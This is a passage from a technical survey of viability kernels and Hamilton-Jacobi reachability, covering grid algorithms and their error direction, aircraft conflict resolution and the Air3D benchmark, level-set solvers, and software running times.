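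For games, Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*, use outward normals instead of cones. A vector $\nu$ is normal to $K$ at $x$ if $x$ is the closest point of $K$ to $x+\nu$, a definition that needs no gradient and so also works at kinks. Their condition for every such normal is

$$\max_d \min_u \; \nu \cdot f(x,u,d) \le 0.$$

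In the discriminating kernel, the control can keep the velocity from pointing outward whatever the disturbance does. The control responds to the present disturbance here, whereas for the tube the disturbance responds to the control. In the game $x' = |u-d| - 0.5$ from the previous section, with $K$ the states $x \ge 0$, the discriminating kernel is all of $K$, but under the tube's convention no state is safe forever. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, call the kernel under the tube's convention the leadership kernel. Others use "discriminating kernel" for both, so unless the dynamics are separable, it is worth checking which player responds to the other.

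*Some Essential Constructive Foundations for Systems and Control* (2026) proves that if the velocity violates the tangency condition by at most $\delta$, the state is at most $\delta t$ away from $K$ after time $t$. For $\delta = 0.1$ m/s, this bound is one metre after ten seconds.

### When the kernel is the complement of the tube

Suppose $K$ is the complement of the failure set. A trajectory stays in $K$ throughout the horizon exactly when it never enters the failure set during that time, so under some conditions the kernel of $K$ is the complement of the tube. Mitchell (2015), in *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations of Viability*, uses this relation to compute kernels with software written for tubes.

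In kernel theory, $K$ is closed and the failure set is open, so a car that stops exactly at the wall is safe. The convention for the tube counts the same car as failed. The two conventions can give different answers only at states with $V = 0$, which normally form a thin boundary.

The kernel and the tube must also have the same horizon. A kernel usually has an infinite horizon, in which case its complement is the infinite-horizon tube. For a car with a top speed of 15 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², a three-second horizon is enough to find the whole kernel, but without a top speed, no finite horizon would be enough. Aubin treats finite horizons by adding a clock to the state. If there is a disturbance, the kernel and the tube must also be defined with the same player having the information advantage.

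### Deleting states from a grid

Saint-Pierre's *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994) replaces continuous motion with short time steps. Let $G(x)$ be the set of states that the system can reach from $x$ in one step. The algorithm starts with $K_0 = K$ and repeats

$$K_{n+1} = \{\, x \in K_n : G(x) \text{ contains a state of } K_n \,\}.$$

The viability kernel algorithm deletes every state whose successors all lie outside the current set. Each round of deletions can leave other states without a successor in the set, so the algorithm repeats until nothing changes, which takes a finite number of rounds on a finite grid.

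Suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s², time advances in one-second steps, the speed is 0, 5, 10 or 15 m/s, and grid points are 2.5 m apart. In each step the driver either coasts or brakes fully. One second of full braking lowers the speed by 5 m/s and covers $v - 2.5$ metres, so the car always lands on a grid point. The table gives the shortest distance, in metres, that remains in the set at each speed.

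| Speed (m/s) | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 12.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

A car 20 m from the wall at 15 m/s is 7.5 m away at 10 m/s after one second of braking, and at the wall at 5 m/s after two. Round 1 deletes the state at the wall, because its successors are beyond the wall. Round 2 deletes the state at 7.5 m, and round 3 the one at 20 m. A fourth round changes nothing, and the shortest remaining distance at each speed is exactly $v^2/(2a)$. The states of $K$ deleted by the end of rounds 1, 2 and 3 are those in the tubes for one, two and three seconds.

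### Which way the grid errs

The result is exact only because the car always lands on a grid point. If the points are 5 m apart, a car that brakes from 10 m/s covers 7.5 m and lands between two of them. Only coasting would lead to a grid point, and on a finite grid the algorithm would eventually delete every state in which the car is moving. Saint-Pierre's algorithm therefore enlarges the set of successors to include nearby grid points.

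Suppose the algorithm enlarges the set by 2.5 m in each direction. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 5 m from the wall, would be 2.5 m beyond the wall after a second of braking, but the enlarged set includes the grid point at the wall. The enlargement has the same effect at the next step, so the algorithm keeps a state from which the car certainly crashes. Enlargement makes the kernel too large and the tube too small, which produces false-safe states.

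One can also round the other way and keep a state only if *every* grid point near the landing point is still in the set. These are the shortest distances, in metres, that each rule calls safe on the 5 m grid:

| Speed (m/s) | Exact | At least one nearby point must survive | All nearby points must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 15 | 30 |

Enlarging the successors by half a grid spacing is enough here to make the computed kernel contain the true one, but not in general. Let $\tau$ be the time step, $\alpha$ the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, $M$ the greatest speed of the state and $\ell$ the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Approximating a step by following the initial velocity for time $\tau$ gives an error of at most $M\ell\tau^2/2$. Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove that the computed kernel contains the true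 one if one enlarges the successors by this bound plus $(2+\ell\tau)\alpha$ to account for the grid.

Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case*, prove that the computed kernels converge to the true kernel as the time step and the grid spacing shrink. For Lipschitz dynamics, the spacing has to shrink as fast as the square of the time step. Halving the time step therefore requires a quarter of the spacing, which takes 16 times as many grid points in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in six. They test the method on a problem with a known answer. A point in a square drifts away from the centre at a speed equal to its distance from the centre, and the control can push it in any direction with strength $c$. For $c$ up to half the width of the square, the kernel is the disc of radius $c$.

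Liniger and Lygeros developed the cautious rule for miniature race cars on a track 37 cm wide. They treated the grid error as a disturbance and computed a discriminating kernel. For any state in the cell around a surviving grid point, some control then leads to another surviving cell. On their finer grid, which had 157 million points, the discriminating kernel took 4.6 days to compute and the viability kernel took 12 hours. With a kernel computed in advance, the car's planner could discard unsafe paths early, and its median planning time fell from 44 milliseconds to about one.

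In simulations of 10,000 time steps, the car was outside its track limits in 10 steps without a kernel, in 3 with the ordinary kernel on the finer grid, and in 6 with the cautious one. Liniger and Lygeros conclude from their simulations and experiments that the cautious kernel makes driving safer, but these counts are too small to show it. The guarantee covers only the planner's simplified model, in which the car changes speed instantly between segments of its path.

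*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the value function $V$. For each grid cell and control, the algorithm computes a region guaranteed to contain every successor of every state in the cell. The lower bound identifies cells that are definitely safe and, if there are finitely many controls, the upper bound identifies cells that are definitely in the tube. The algorithm then splits the undecided cells and recomputes the bounds. It applies to discrete-time systems, and they tested it on five with up to five state variables.

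### Comparison with the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

In his 2004 lecture slides, *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation*, Mitchell describes the two routes as theoretically equivalent, but they have different strengths in practice. Mitchell and colleagues credit kernel methods with handling state constraints and some discontinuous dynamics, and with numerical schemes that guarantee the direction of the error. The race car's planner has discontinuous dynamics because it switches between 129 fixed combinations of speed and turning. At the border between two combinations, Liniger and Lygeros let $F$ include the velocities of both. The advantage of kernel methods in handling constraints has narrowed since 2005, because the later reach-avoid equations also handle forbidden states.

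The main weakness of kernel methods is that they give only a yes or no at each grid point. The computed boundary is therefore accurate only to about the grid spacing, whereas a continuous $V$ can locate it between grid points. According to Mitchell's 2015 summary, kernel algorithms need a finer grid to match the accuracy of the Hamilton-Jacobi method. A kernel also gives no safety margin, which a safety filter needs to decide when to intervene. At 10 m/s, for example, cars 11 m and 100 m from the wall are both classified as safe, though $V$ is 1 m for the first and 90 m for the second.

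Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016) argue that grid methods are not strictly guaranteed, because computers round numbers.

### Linear systems with many variables

Both routes become impractical on a grid when there are many state variables. For linear systems, Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues avoided the grid by storing each set as a simple geometric shape. *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets* established the link between the kernel and reachable sets, and *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems* developed it into several algorithms. Each round computes the states from which some control reaches the current set in one step, and keeps those in $K$. Because the control can make a new choice at every step, this avoids the problem that the union of backward reachable sets need not equal the tube.

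In continuous time, the system could leave $K$ and return between two steps. To rule this out, the method first shrinks $K$ by $M\tau$, the farthest the state can move in one step. The kernel it computes therefore always lies inside the true kernel.

Polytopes, shapes with flat faces, can give the exact kernel for linear systems in discrete time but become too complicated beyond about four dimensions. Ellipsoids have fixed complexity but underestimate the kernel. The support-vector method finds points on the kernel's boundary in chosen directions and joins them up, and using more directions gives a more accurate shape. Maidens and colleagues applied it to a 20-variable model of heat in a rod and a six-variable model of the anaesthetic propofol in a child. The propofol computation took 693 seconds. States with little of the drug in the slowly absorbing tissues were outside the kernel because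 the permitted infusion rate could not keep concentrations within limits, which supports giving a larger initial dose.

According to Mitchell's summary, the support-vector method had not been extended to continuous time or to disturbances. The ellipsoidal method had been extended to both, and it was applied to a 12-variable quadrotor model. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) splits a linear system into smaller ones and treats the variables of one part as a disturbance to the other. This is conservative because the real variables need not behave in the worst possible way. *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (Mitchell, Budzis and Bolyachevets, 2019) uses zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes, to compute inner approximations for a nonlinear six-variable quadrotor model.

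### Kernels in recent work

Recent papers apply kernels to neural networks and robots. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) applies the deletion algorithm to boxes of states instead of grid points and bounds the network's output over each box. The algorithm splits undecided boxes and discards any that are still undecided once they are smaller than a chosen size, so the final set lies inside the true kernel. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* uses a grid version of the tangency condition to prove that repairing a value function only where necessary still produces a control-invariant set.

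VBOC, a method for robots, searches for the kernel's boundary directly. It fixes a robot's position and direction of motion, then finds the highest speed from which the robot can still come to rest without breaking a constraint. For a car 10 m from the wall, that speed would be 10 m/s. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) uses a conservative kernel computed this way in a multirotor drone's controller, and *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) applies the method to robot arms. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* also notes that being able to come to rest is a stricter requirement than viability. An aircraft that can circle forever within its permitted airspace is in the viability kernel even if it can never stop.

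## Two aircraft on a collision course

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability took shape in the late 1990s, when engineers at Berkeley asked whether aircraft could stay apart without a ground controller. Much of the mathematics they needed came from earlier work on pursuit.

### Pursuit games

In the 1950s and 1960s Rufus Isaacs analysed games in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader while both move continuously. *Differential Game Theory*, another section of LaValle's textbook, presents one of the most famous, the homicidal chauffeur. The driver of a fast car that cannot turn sharply tries to run down a pedestrian, who is slower but can change direction at once. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) describes the aim in such games as finding strategies that guarantee each side a certain result whatever the other does.

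If capture counts as failure, the starting positions from which the pursuer can force a capture form a backward reachable tube. From any other position, the evader can always escape. The evader's input is the control, and the pursuer's input is the disturbance.

### Free flight

Airliners in the 1990s mostly followed fixed routes, and controllers on the ground kept them apart. MIT Technology Review's *Delayed Takeoff* recounts that a student named Cotton had proposed an alternative in his 1965 master's thesis, in which aircraft could exchange data automatically and maintain their own separation. In 1995 a task force advising the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended a version of this idea, called free flight. Lopez reported at the time that pilots and airlines would set their own flight paths, and controllers would step in only to prevent accidents.

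Letting crews choose their own routes promised to make air travel more efficient, because fixed routes stopped aircraft from flying directly to their destinations or using favourable winds. *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management* (Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry, 1998) cites forecasts that US air traffic would grow by 3 to 5 percent a year, at a time when most control centres relied on computers that were nearly 30 years old. But if any crew may change course, nearby crews can no longer rely on its flight plan. Aircraft already carried a system that told pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft came too close, but nobody had formally verified its advice.

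### The view from one cockpit

In US airspace at the time, each aircraft cruising between airports had a protected zone around it, a cylinder with a radius of 2.5 nautical miles. Two zones overlap when the aircraft are less than five miles apart. Whether this happens depends only on where one aircraft is relative to the other, so Tomlin and colleagues placed aircraft 1 at the origin, pointing along the $x$ axis. Aircraft 2 then has a relative position $(x_r, y_r)$ and a relative heading $\phi$. This reduces the six variables of two aircraft in a plane to three:

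$$x_r' = -v_1 + v_2\cos\phi + \omega_1 y_r,$$

$$y_r' = v_2 \sin\phi - \omega_1 x_r, \qquad \phi' = \omega_2 - \omega_1.$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the turn rates. The term $-v_1$ comes from the forward motion of aircraft 1, which makes everything else appear to move backward. The terms with $\omega_1$ account for the rotation of the coordinate frame when aircraft 1 turns. The failure set is the five-mile cylinder $x_r^2 + y_r^2 \le 25$, at any relative heading.

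The control is the speed or turn rate of aircraft 1, and the disturbance is that of aircraft 2. The intentions of aircraft 2's crew are unknown, so the analysis makes the same worst-case assumption about them as it does about wind, even though the aircraft is not really hostile.

Tomlin and colleagues already used the $\min(0,H)$ form of the tube equation, but they assumed that its solution stayed smooth, which was false when the aircraft could steer. They traced the tube's boundary backward from the edge of the cylinder and stopped when either aircraft's best turn first changed direction, because kinks appear at that point.

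When the aircraft can change only their speeds, aircraft 1 should fly as slowly as it can if aircraft 2 is ahead and as fast as it can if aircraft 2 is behind. In the worst case, aircraft 2 flies as fast as it can while approaching and as slowly as it can while moving away.

They proposed using the tube as what later work calls a safety filter, which leaves the crew free to save fuel or keep passengers comfortable until aircraft 2 reaches the tube's boundary.

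### A manoeuvre with numbers

In the main example, aircraft 2 crosses the path of aircraft 1 at a right angle, from right to left. Aircraft 1 has a speed between 2 and 4, and aircraft 2 has a speed between 1 and 5, in units scaled to make the plots readable. With $\phi = 90°$ and no turning, the dynamics reduce to $x_r' = -v_1$ and $y_r' = v_2$.

Suppose aircraft 2 is 16 miles ahead and 16 miles to the right. If it always flies at the same speed as aircraft 1, the two approach each other along a straight line until they collide. Aircraft 1 cannot prevent this by changing speed, because aircraft 2 can match any speed from 2 to 4. The same is true at any starting distance on that bearing.

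Now let both aircraft turn left by 45° at the same moment. Their relative heading is still 90°, but aircraft 2 is now directly to the right of aircraft 1, 22.6 miles away. If aircraft 1 flies at its full speed of 4, it crosses in front. Even if aircraft 2 flies at 5, the closest the two can come is

$$22.6 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2+5^2}} \approx 14.1 \text{ miles}.$$

By the same calculation, a left turn on this bearing keeps the aircraft more than five miles apart if they start turning when they are at least about 8.1 miles apart. If both turn right, aircraft 1 has to slow down and pass behind the other, and they need to start turning when they are at least about 11.2 miles apart.

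The full manoeuvre is a sequence of flight modes. Both aircraft cruise until they are a certain distance apart, turn by 45°, and fly until each has moved sideways by a set distance. They then return to their original heading, and once they are far enough apart, they turn back toward their original paths. This model is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines continuous motion within each mode with sudden switches between modes.

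Tomlin and colleagues computed the unsafe states of a hybrid system with an operator called $\mathrm{Pre}$. For a set $K$ of unsafe states, $\mathrm{Pre}(K)$ contains two kinds of state:

- states from which aircraft 2 can force the motion into $K$ without a change of mode, whatever aircraft 1 does
- states from which a switch of mode leads directly into $K$.

The computation starts with the five-mile cylinder in every mode and applies $\mathrm{Pre}$ repeatedly until the result stops changing. The continuous part of each step is a Hamilton-Jacobi problem, and the switches between modes require only bookkeeping. Turning both aircraft by 45° rotates their relative position, so the unsafe sets for the turned modes are rotated copies of the one for cruising.

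They restricted the analysis to a 25-mile alert zone around aircraft 1, left the switching distances and the sideways displacement open, and allowed turns in either direction. The states from which no choice could keep the aircraft safe were those in every mode's unsafe set, a much smaller region than the unsafe set for cruising. With the switches placed at the edge of this region, the computation finished after three rounds.

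The proof's worst case covers only uncertainty in the speed of aircraft 2. The proof assumes that both crews carry out the manoeuvre, turning in the agreed direction at the same instant, and that both aircraft can change heading instantly. Tomlin, Mitchell and Ghosh (2001), in *Safety verification of conflict resolution manoeuvres*, extended the approach to modes with a constant bank angle, in which the aircraft turn gradually. They describe the resulting manoeuvres as "rules of the road", proven safe within the limits of the models.

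### Air3D

If both aircraft can steer freely, the tube has to be computed numerically in three variables. Mitchell and colleagues did this in 2005 for two identical aircraft with fixed speeds, and the problem is now widely known as Air3D. The dynamics are the relative equations above, with the turn rates as inputs. Both speeds are 5, both turn rates lie between $-1$ and 1, and the failure set again has a radius of 5. If the units are miles and minutes, each aircraft flies at 300 miles per hour and turns by at most about one degree per second. The Hamiltonian is

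$$H = 5p_1(\cos\phi - 1) + 5p_2\sin\phi + |p_1 y_r - p_2 x_r - p_3| - |p_3|,$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the components of the gradient of $V$. The first absolute value comes from the evader's best turn and the second from the pursuer's. The tube stops growing after about 2.6 minutes.

Air3D is valuable because its solution is known. Merz solved the game in 1972 in *The Game of Two Identical Cars*, with the pursuer at the origin, and credited Isaacs with first posing the problem of two cars. In *Games of Two Identical Vehicles*, Mitchell (2001) reworked the solution with the evader at the origin, which gives a tube of a different shape for the same game.

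The solution describes the tube in slices, each with a fixed relative heading. The boundary of each slice generally consists of half of the five-mile circle and two curves that meet at a sharp point. If both sides play optimally from any state on these curves, the closest the aircraft get is exactly five miles. Each aircraft turns left or right at its full rate, except that the pursuer sometimes flies straight, so the paths consist of arcs and straight lines.

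The slice for two aircraft flying directly at each other is simple enough to work out by hand. The evader turns as hard as it can until the end. The pursuer turns the opposite way at first, then flies straight, and finishes directly behind the evader on the same heading, exactly five miles back. If the evader turns through a total angle of $90° + s$, the pursuer has to turn through $90° - s$ for the headings to match. Requiring the positions to match as well gives, with $s$ in radians,

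$$\tan s = s + \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad D = \frac{10}{\cos s},$$

where $D$ is the starting distance. The solution is $s \approx 0.975$, or about 56°. The evader therefore turns through 146° and the pursuer through 34°, and $D$ is about 17.8 miles. If the aircraft start closer together than this, the evader cannot be sure of keeping five miles away. At the tip of the slice, turning left and turning right are equally good for the evader, which is why $V$ has a kink there.

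For other headings, finding the sharp point requires solving two trigonometric equations numerically. *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution* (Mitchell, 2020) therefore calls the solution "almost" analytic. A computer can solve these equations to nearly full machine precision, so the answer can be treated as exact for testing.

### The measured error

Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, compared the exact boundary with boundaries computed on grids of different sizes. He took 238,597 points on the exact boundary, where $V$ should be zero, and looked up the computed $V$ at each. The size of that value is roughly the distance by which the computed boundary is misplaced. These are the results for four of the six grids, with distances in miles:

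| Grid points per axis (approx.) | Grid spacing | Average error | Largest error | Largest error in grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.013 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 79 | 0.33 | 0.006 | 0.34 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.004 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| 159 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.21 | 1.27 |

From the coarsest grid to the finest, the spacing shrinks by a factor of about three, the average error by a factor of seven, and the largest error by a factor of two. The largest error therefore grows when measured in grid cells. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the same test as showing an average error below 3 percent of a grid cell and a largest error of about one cell.

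For safety, the largest error matters more. A simpler numerical method that Mitchell ran for comparison had its largest errors, more than two grid cells, along the sharp edge of the tube. His measurements do not include the direction of the errors, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that they can go either way. But the method adds a little artificial smoothing to stay stable, and too much smoothing rounds off sharp corners. Rounding off an edge that sticks out would leave false-safe states. On the finest grid, a margin of about a quarter of a mile would have covered every error Mitchell found.

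The choice of coordinates also matters. When Mitchell tried in 2001 to compute the tube with the pursuer at the origin, part of it was so thin at the edge that the solver fell far short of resolving its full extent. Without the exact answer for comparison, a viewer might not have noticed that anything was missing.

### What a known answer can test

Other checks can miss errors that an exact answer reveals. Results that converge as the grid is refined may converge to the solution of the wrong equation, and two programs can agree because they share a mistake. Comparing the computed boundary with an exact one tests the equation, the numerical method and the code together, and it gives the error as a distance. However, Mitchell's measurement used only points on the true boundary, so it would not detect a spurious unsafe region elsewhere.

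The exact answer is also independent of the theorem, because Merz derived it by following optimal paths, not by solving the equation for $V$ on a grid. This independence proved useful when Mitchell reported in 2020 that André Platzer had found a circular argument in one half of the 2005 proof. The version in Mitchell's thesis still works, but it proves a slightly weaker claim, which differs only at states where $V$ is exactly zero.

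Air3D is hard for a problem with only three variables. The dynamics are nonlinear, the two sides have opposite aims, and the tube is nonconvex with a sharp edge. Some states have two different optimal paths, which can cause errors in methods that search for a single best path. Even so, a solver that handles three variables well may fail with nine. The exact solution applies only when both vehicles have the same speed and minimum turning radius, and Mitchell sees no obvious way to extend it to vehicles that take time to change speed.

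One partial workaround is to pose Air3D without the relative coordinates, which makes it a problem in six variables with the same known answer. This tests whether a solver can handle six variables, but the tube still depends only on the three relative coordinates, so a method that happens to exploit that structure will look better than it is.

With several pursuers and one evader, the exact solution for each pair gives part of the tube. If any one pursuer could capture the evader alone, the state is unsafe. But pursuers can together herd the evader into a position that none of them could have forced alone, so a state that is safe against each pursuer separately may still be unsafe. Comparison with the pairwise solutions can therefore reveal some states that a solver wrongly labels safe in a larger problem, but cannot show that there are none. The neural solvers described later face this difficulty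 when they move from Air3D to three or more vehicles.

### From recorded flights to real ones

Mitchell and colleagues also applied the method to recorded air traffic over northern California and Nevada. They computed tubes in advance for a range of realistic speeds and turn rates. They treated each pair of aircraft whose flight plans might conflict as two games, checking whether either aircraft was inside the other's tube. In one case, an aircraft flying from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the tube of a second aircraft arriving in San Francisco from Philadelphia. According to the records, a controller resolved the conflict by telling the second aircraft to descend to 24,000 feet.

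They ran about 1,600 such cases and report that the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. In lecture slides from the previous year, Mitchell (2004) gives 25 detected conflicts and two false alarms for a one-hour sample of 1,590 pairs. The low number of false alarms is encouraging, because controllers soon learn to ignore a system that raises many. The evidence that the method misses nothing is weaker, because if 25 conflicts occurred and it caught them all, it could still miss about one in ten in the long run. The test was also retrospective, and no controller acted on the alerts.

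Rodney Teo and Claire Tomlin applied the same kind of game to aircraft landing side by side on closely spaced parallel runways, a practice normally not allowed in poor visibility. If one aircraft strays toward the other's path, the tube shows how long the other can wait before it must break away. Teo, Jung Soon Jang and Tomlin later demonstrated this in flight with unmanned aircraft.

When all the traffic is drones, the number of vehicles makes the computation difficult, because each one adds several variables. Mo Chen, Tomlin and others proposed ranking the vehicles by priority. Each vehicle plans its route around those ranked above it, treating them as moving obstacles, so every computation involves the dynamics of only one vehicle. This keeps the computation manageable, but the guarantee depends on every vehicle following the scheme. They tested it mainly in simulation.

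Free flight was only partly adopted. *National Airspace System* (1998), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the FAA had fully carried out one of the 35 recommendations due by the end of 1997. The FAA estimated that a programme letting airlines choose more direct routes was saving them over $40 million a year, but controllers were to keep the final say over traffic. By 2000, the changes under way pointed to more central control, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics the Fallacies of Free Flight* (2000).

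In a 2016 NASA report, *A Review of Function Allocation and En Route Separation Assurance*, Lewis, Aweiss and colleagues found that crews flying on instruments were still generally not responsible for keeping their distance from other aircraft. Researchers had built and tested many prototypes, but progress toward using any advanced system in real traffic had stalled, and the FAA had not decided how to divide responsibility between the cockpit and the ground.

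## Solving the equation on a grid

A level-set solver produced the Air3D tubes that Mitchell compared with the exact solution. Such a solver stores $V$ at the points of a regular grid and steps backward in time from $V = l$. The tube's boundary is the level set $V = 0$, which gives the method its name.

### One step of the solver

If $s = T - t$ is the length of the horizon, the tube equation becomes $V_s = \min(0, H)$, so each step needs an estimate of $H$ at every grid point. Mitchell and colleagues used the following method in 2005, and current programs still follow it closely.

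1. Along each axis, the solver estimates two slopes of $V$: $p^-$ from the values to the left of the grid point and $p^+$ from those to the right. The two nearly agree where $V$ is smooth and differ at a kink.
2. It puts the average slope into $H$ and finds the best control and the worst disturbance at that one state. In Air3D this takes only the signs of two numbers.
3. It adds a smoothing term, without which small errors can grow into wild oscillations. Along one axis, the result is the Lax-Friedrichs Hamiltonian
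$$\hat H = H\!\left(\frac{p^- + p^+}{2}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(p^+ - p^-),$$
where $\alpha$ is usually the top speed at which the state can move along that axis. Each further axis contributes its own smoothing term.
4. It adds $\hat H\,\Delta t$ to $V$. The time step $\Delta t$ has to stay below a stability limit, which for one axis with grid spacing $\Delta x$ is $\Delta x/\alpha$. The state then never crosses more than one cell in a step.
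5. It discards any increase in $V$, which keeps $V$ at or below $l$. If the failure set moves, the solver takes the smaller of $V$ and the current $l$ instead.

Mitchell and colleagues estimated the slopes with a scheme called WENO, which uses several neighbouring points and gives little weight to those across a kink. It is fifth-order accurate where $V$ is smooth. But according to *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026), the cap in the last step creates new kinks, and WENO loses its high accuracy near them.

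### An error that can be worked out by hand

The moving point from the theorem section shows how the solver can go wrong. The point travels right at a speed between 1 and 2, and the failure set is $[0,1]$. Suppose the grid points are 0.5 apart, $\alpha = 2$, and the time step is 0.25 seconds, which is exactly at the stability limit. The solver estimates slopes from nearest neighbours only.

At $x = 0$, the first step is exact. Both slopes are $-1$, the smoothing term vanishes, and $V$ falls from 0 to $-0.25$. By the second step, the right-hand slope has changed to $-0.5$, because $V$ cannot fall below $-0.5$ in the middle of the failure set. The average slope gives $H = -0.75$, but the smoothing term adds 0.5, so $V$ falls only to $-0.31$, while the true value is $-0.5$.

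This error spreads to the left. After seven steps, or 1.75 seconds, the solver gives $V = +0.05$ at $x = -1.5$ and labels that state safe. In fact, even at its lowest speed the point gets from there to 0.25, inside the failure set. The state is false-safe. Finer grids, with the time step shortened in proportion, give these values for the same state:

| Grid spacing | Computed $V$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
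| 0.5 | +0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.125 | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| Exact | −0.25 | 0 |

The results converge, but they all overestimate $V$, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Comparing two grids also underestimates the error. $V$ changes by 0.11 between the first two rows, but the remaining error is 0.19.

Much of the error comes from the choice of $\alpha$. To the left of the failure set, the point's best speed is 1, so $\alpha = 1$ is enough there. With that value, even the coarsest grid gives $-0.10$ and the correct label.

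### Why the sign of the error is unknown

The smoothing term raises $V$ in valleys and lowers it on ridges. Protruding parts of the tube lie along valleys in $V$, so smoothing can leave false-safe states at sharp edges like the one in Air3D. $V$ has a ridge at a notch in the boundary, so smoothing fills the notch with false-unsafe states. One tube can contain both errors. Mitchell and colleagues designed their schemes to be as accurate as possible, but unlike some kernel algorithms, the schemes don't guarantee the direction of the error.

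A level-set solver can locate the boundary between grid points. If $V$ is $-0.1$ at one point and $0.3$ at the next, linear interpolation puts the boundary a quarter of the way from the first point to the second. This is how the average error in Air3D could be far smaller than a grid cell.

Weekly and Bayen describe the classical grid tools as provably convergent. Convergence means that the error vanishes as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, but it doesn't determine the size or direction of the error on a given grid. For example, on a pursuit problem with four variables, their solver's tube contained 7.1 to 7.5 percent fewer cells than that of hj_reachability, a widely used library. They traced most of the gap to different rules for extending $V$ past the edge of the grid, and the rest to the smoothing coefficient. Stronger smoothing made their tube about 2 percent larger, whereas it made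 the tube smaller in the moving-point example. With both settings matched, the cell counts agreed to within 0.6 percent, but this shows only that the two programs then solve the same approximate problem.

The usual remedy is to add a margin by treating every state with $V \le \varepsilon$ as unsafe, where $\varepsilon$ is larger than the expected error. When $l$ is a distance, so is $\varepsilon$. On the coarsest grid above, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ would have been enough at $x=-1.5$, but we know that only because we have the exact solution. For a new system, the margin has to be estimated from finer grids or from similar problems with known solutions, so it does not prove that the computed tube contains every unsafe state.

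### The cost of each extra variable

With 101 points per axis, each new state variable multiplies the number of grid points by 101. The table gives the memory needed to store one copy of $V$ in double precision, which takes 8 bytes per value.

| State variables | Values of $V$ | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,201 | 82 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 8.2 megabytes |
| 4 | 104 million | 0.83 gigabytes |
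| 5 | 10.5 billion | 84 gigabytes |
| 6 | 1.06 trillion | 8.5 terabytes |

A grid over ten variables, a modest number for a drone, would take almost 900 million terabytes of memory. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Refining the grid increases running time even faster than memory, because the stability limit also shortens the time step. Halving the spacing multiplies the work by 16 in three variables and by 128 in six.

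A coarser grid needs less memory but is less accurate. With 25 points per axis, six variables need only 244 million values, or about 2 gigabytes. But if one axis covers 100 m, its points are about 4 m apart, and an error of one cell could hide a collision.

### Software and running times

Mitchell's Level Set Toolbox, written in MATLAB, was the first widely used program for these problems. An add-on called helperOC supplies ready-made vehicle models, and Ken Tanabe's BEACLS reimplements both in C++. The Stanford Autonomous Systems Lab wrote hj_reachability, which runs on graphics processors. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, introduced a library that turns a Python description of a system into fast parallel code. They measured these times on a 16-thread desktop processor, using first-order slopes:

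| Grid | Level Set Toolbox | BEACLS | OptimizedDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100³ | 3.8 s | 1.5 s | 0.56 s |
| 60⁴ | 196 s | 244 s | 19 s |
| 40⁵ | 223 s | 4.8 s | 7 s or 0.72 s |
| 25⁶ | not possible | not reported | 24 hours |

Bui and colleagues give two times for OptimizedDP in five variables, one from each of their comparisons. Times in different rows are not comparable, because the horizons or the dynamics must differ. BEACLS and OptimizedDP both finished sooner in five variables than in four, even though the five-variable grid has eight times as many points. The toolbox ran out of memory in six variables because it stores every intermediate quantity as a full array, while OptimizedDP computes these quantities point by point. With second-order slopes, OptimizedDP's results differed from the toolbox's by as much as 0.25 at some grid points.

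Weekly and Bayen's solver, published in November 2026, is much faster than hj_reachability on small grids. On one workstation graphics card, it computes Air3D with 51 points per axis in 8.9 milliseconds, compared with 52. With 101 points per axis, it takes 0.1 seconds. A four-variable pursuit problem with 51 points per axis takes 0.22 seconds, compared with 3.9. These times are for single precision, which rounds numbers more coarsely than double precision. In their tests, this changed no labels in problems with two or three variables and at most 0.1 percent of the tube's cells in problems with four.

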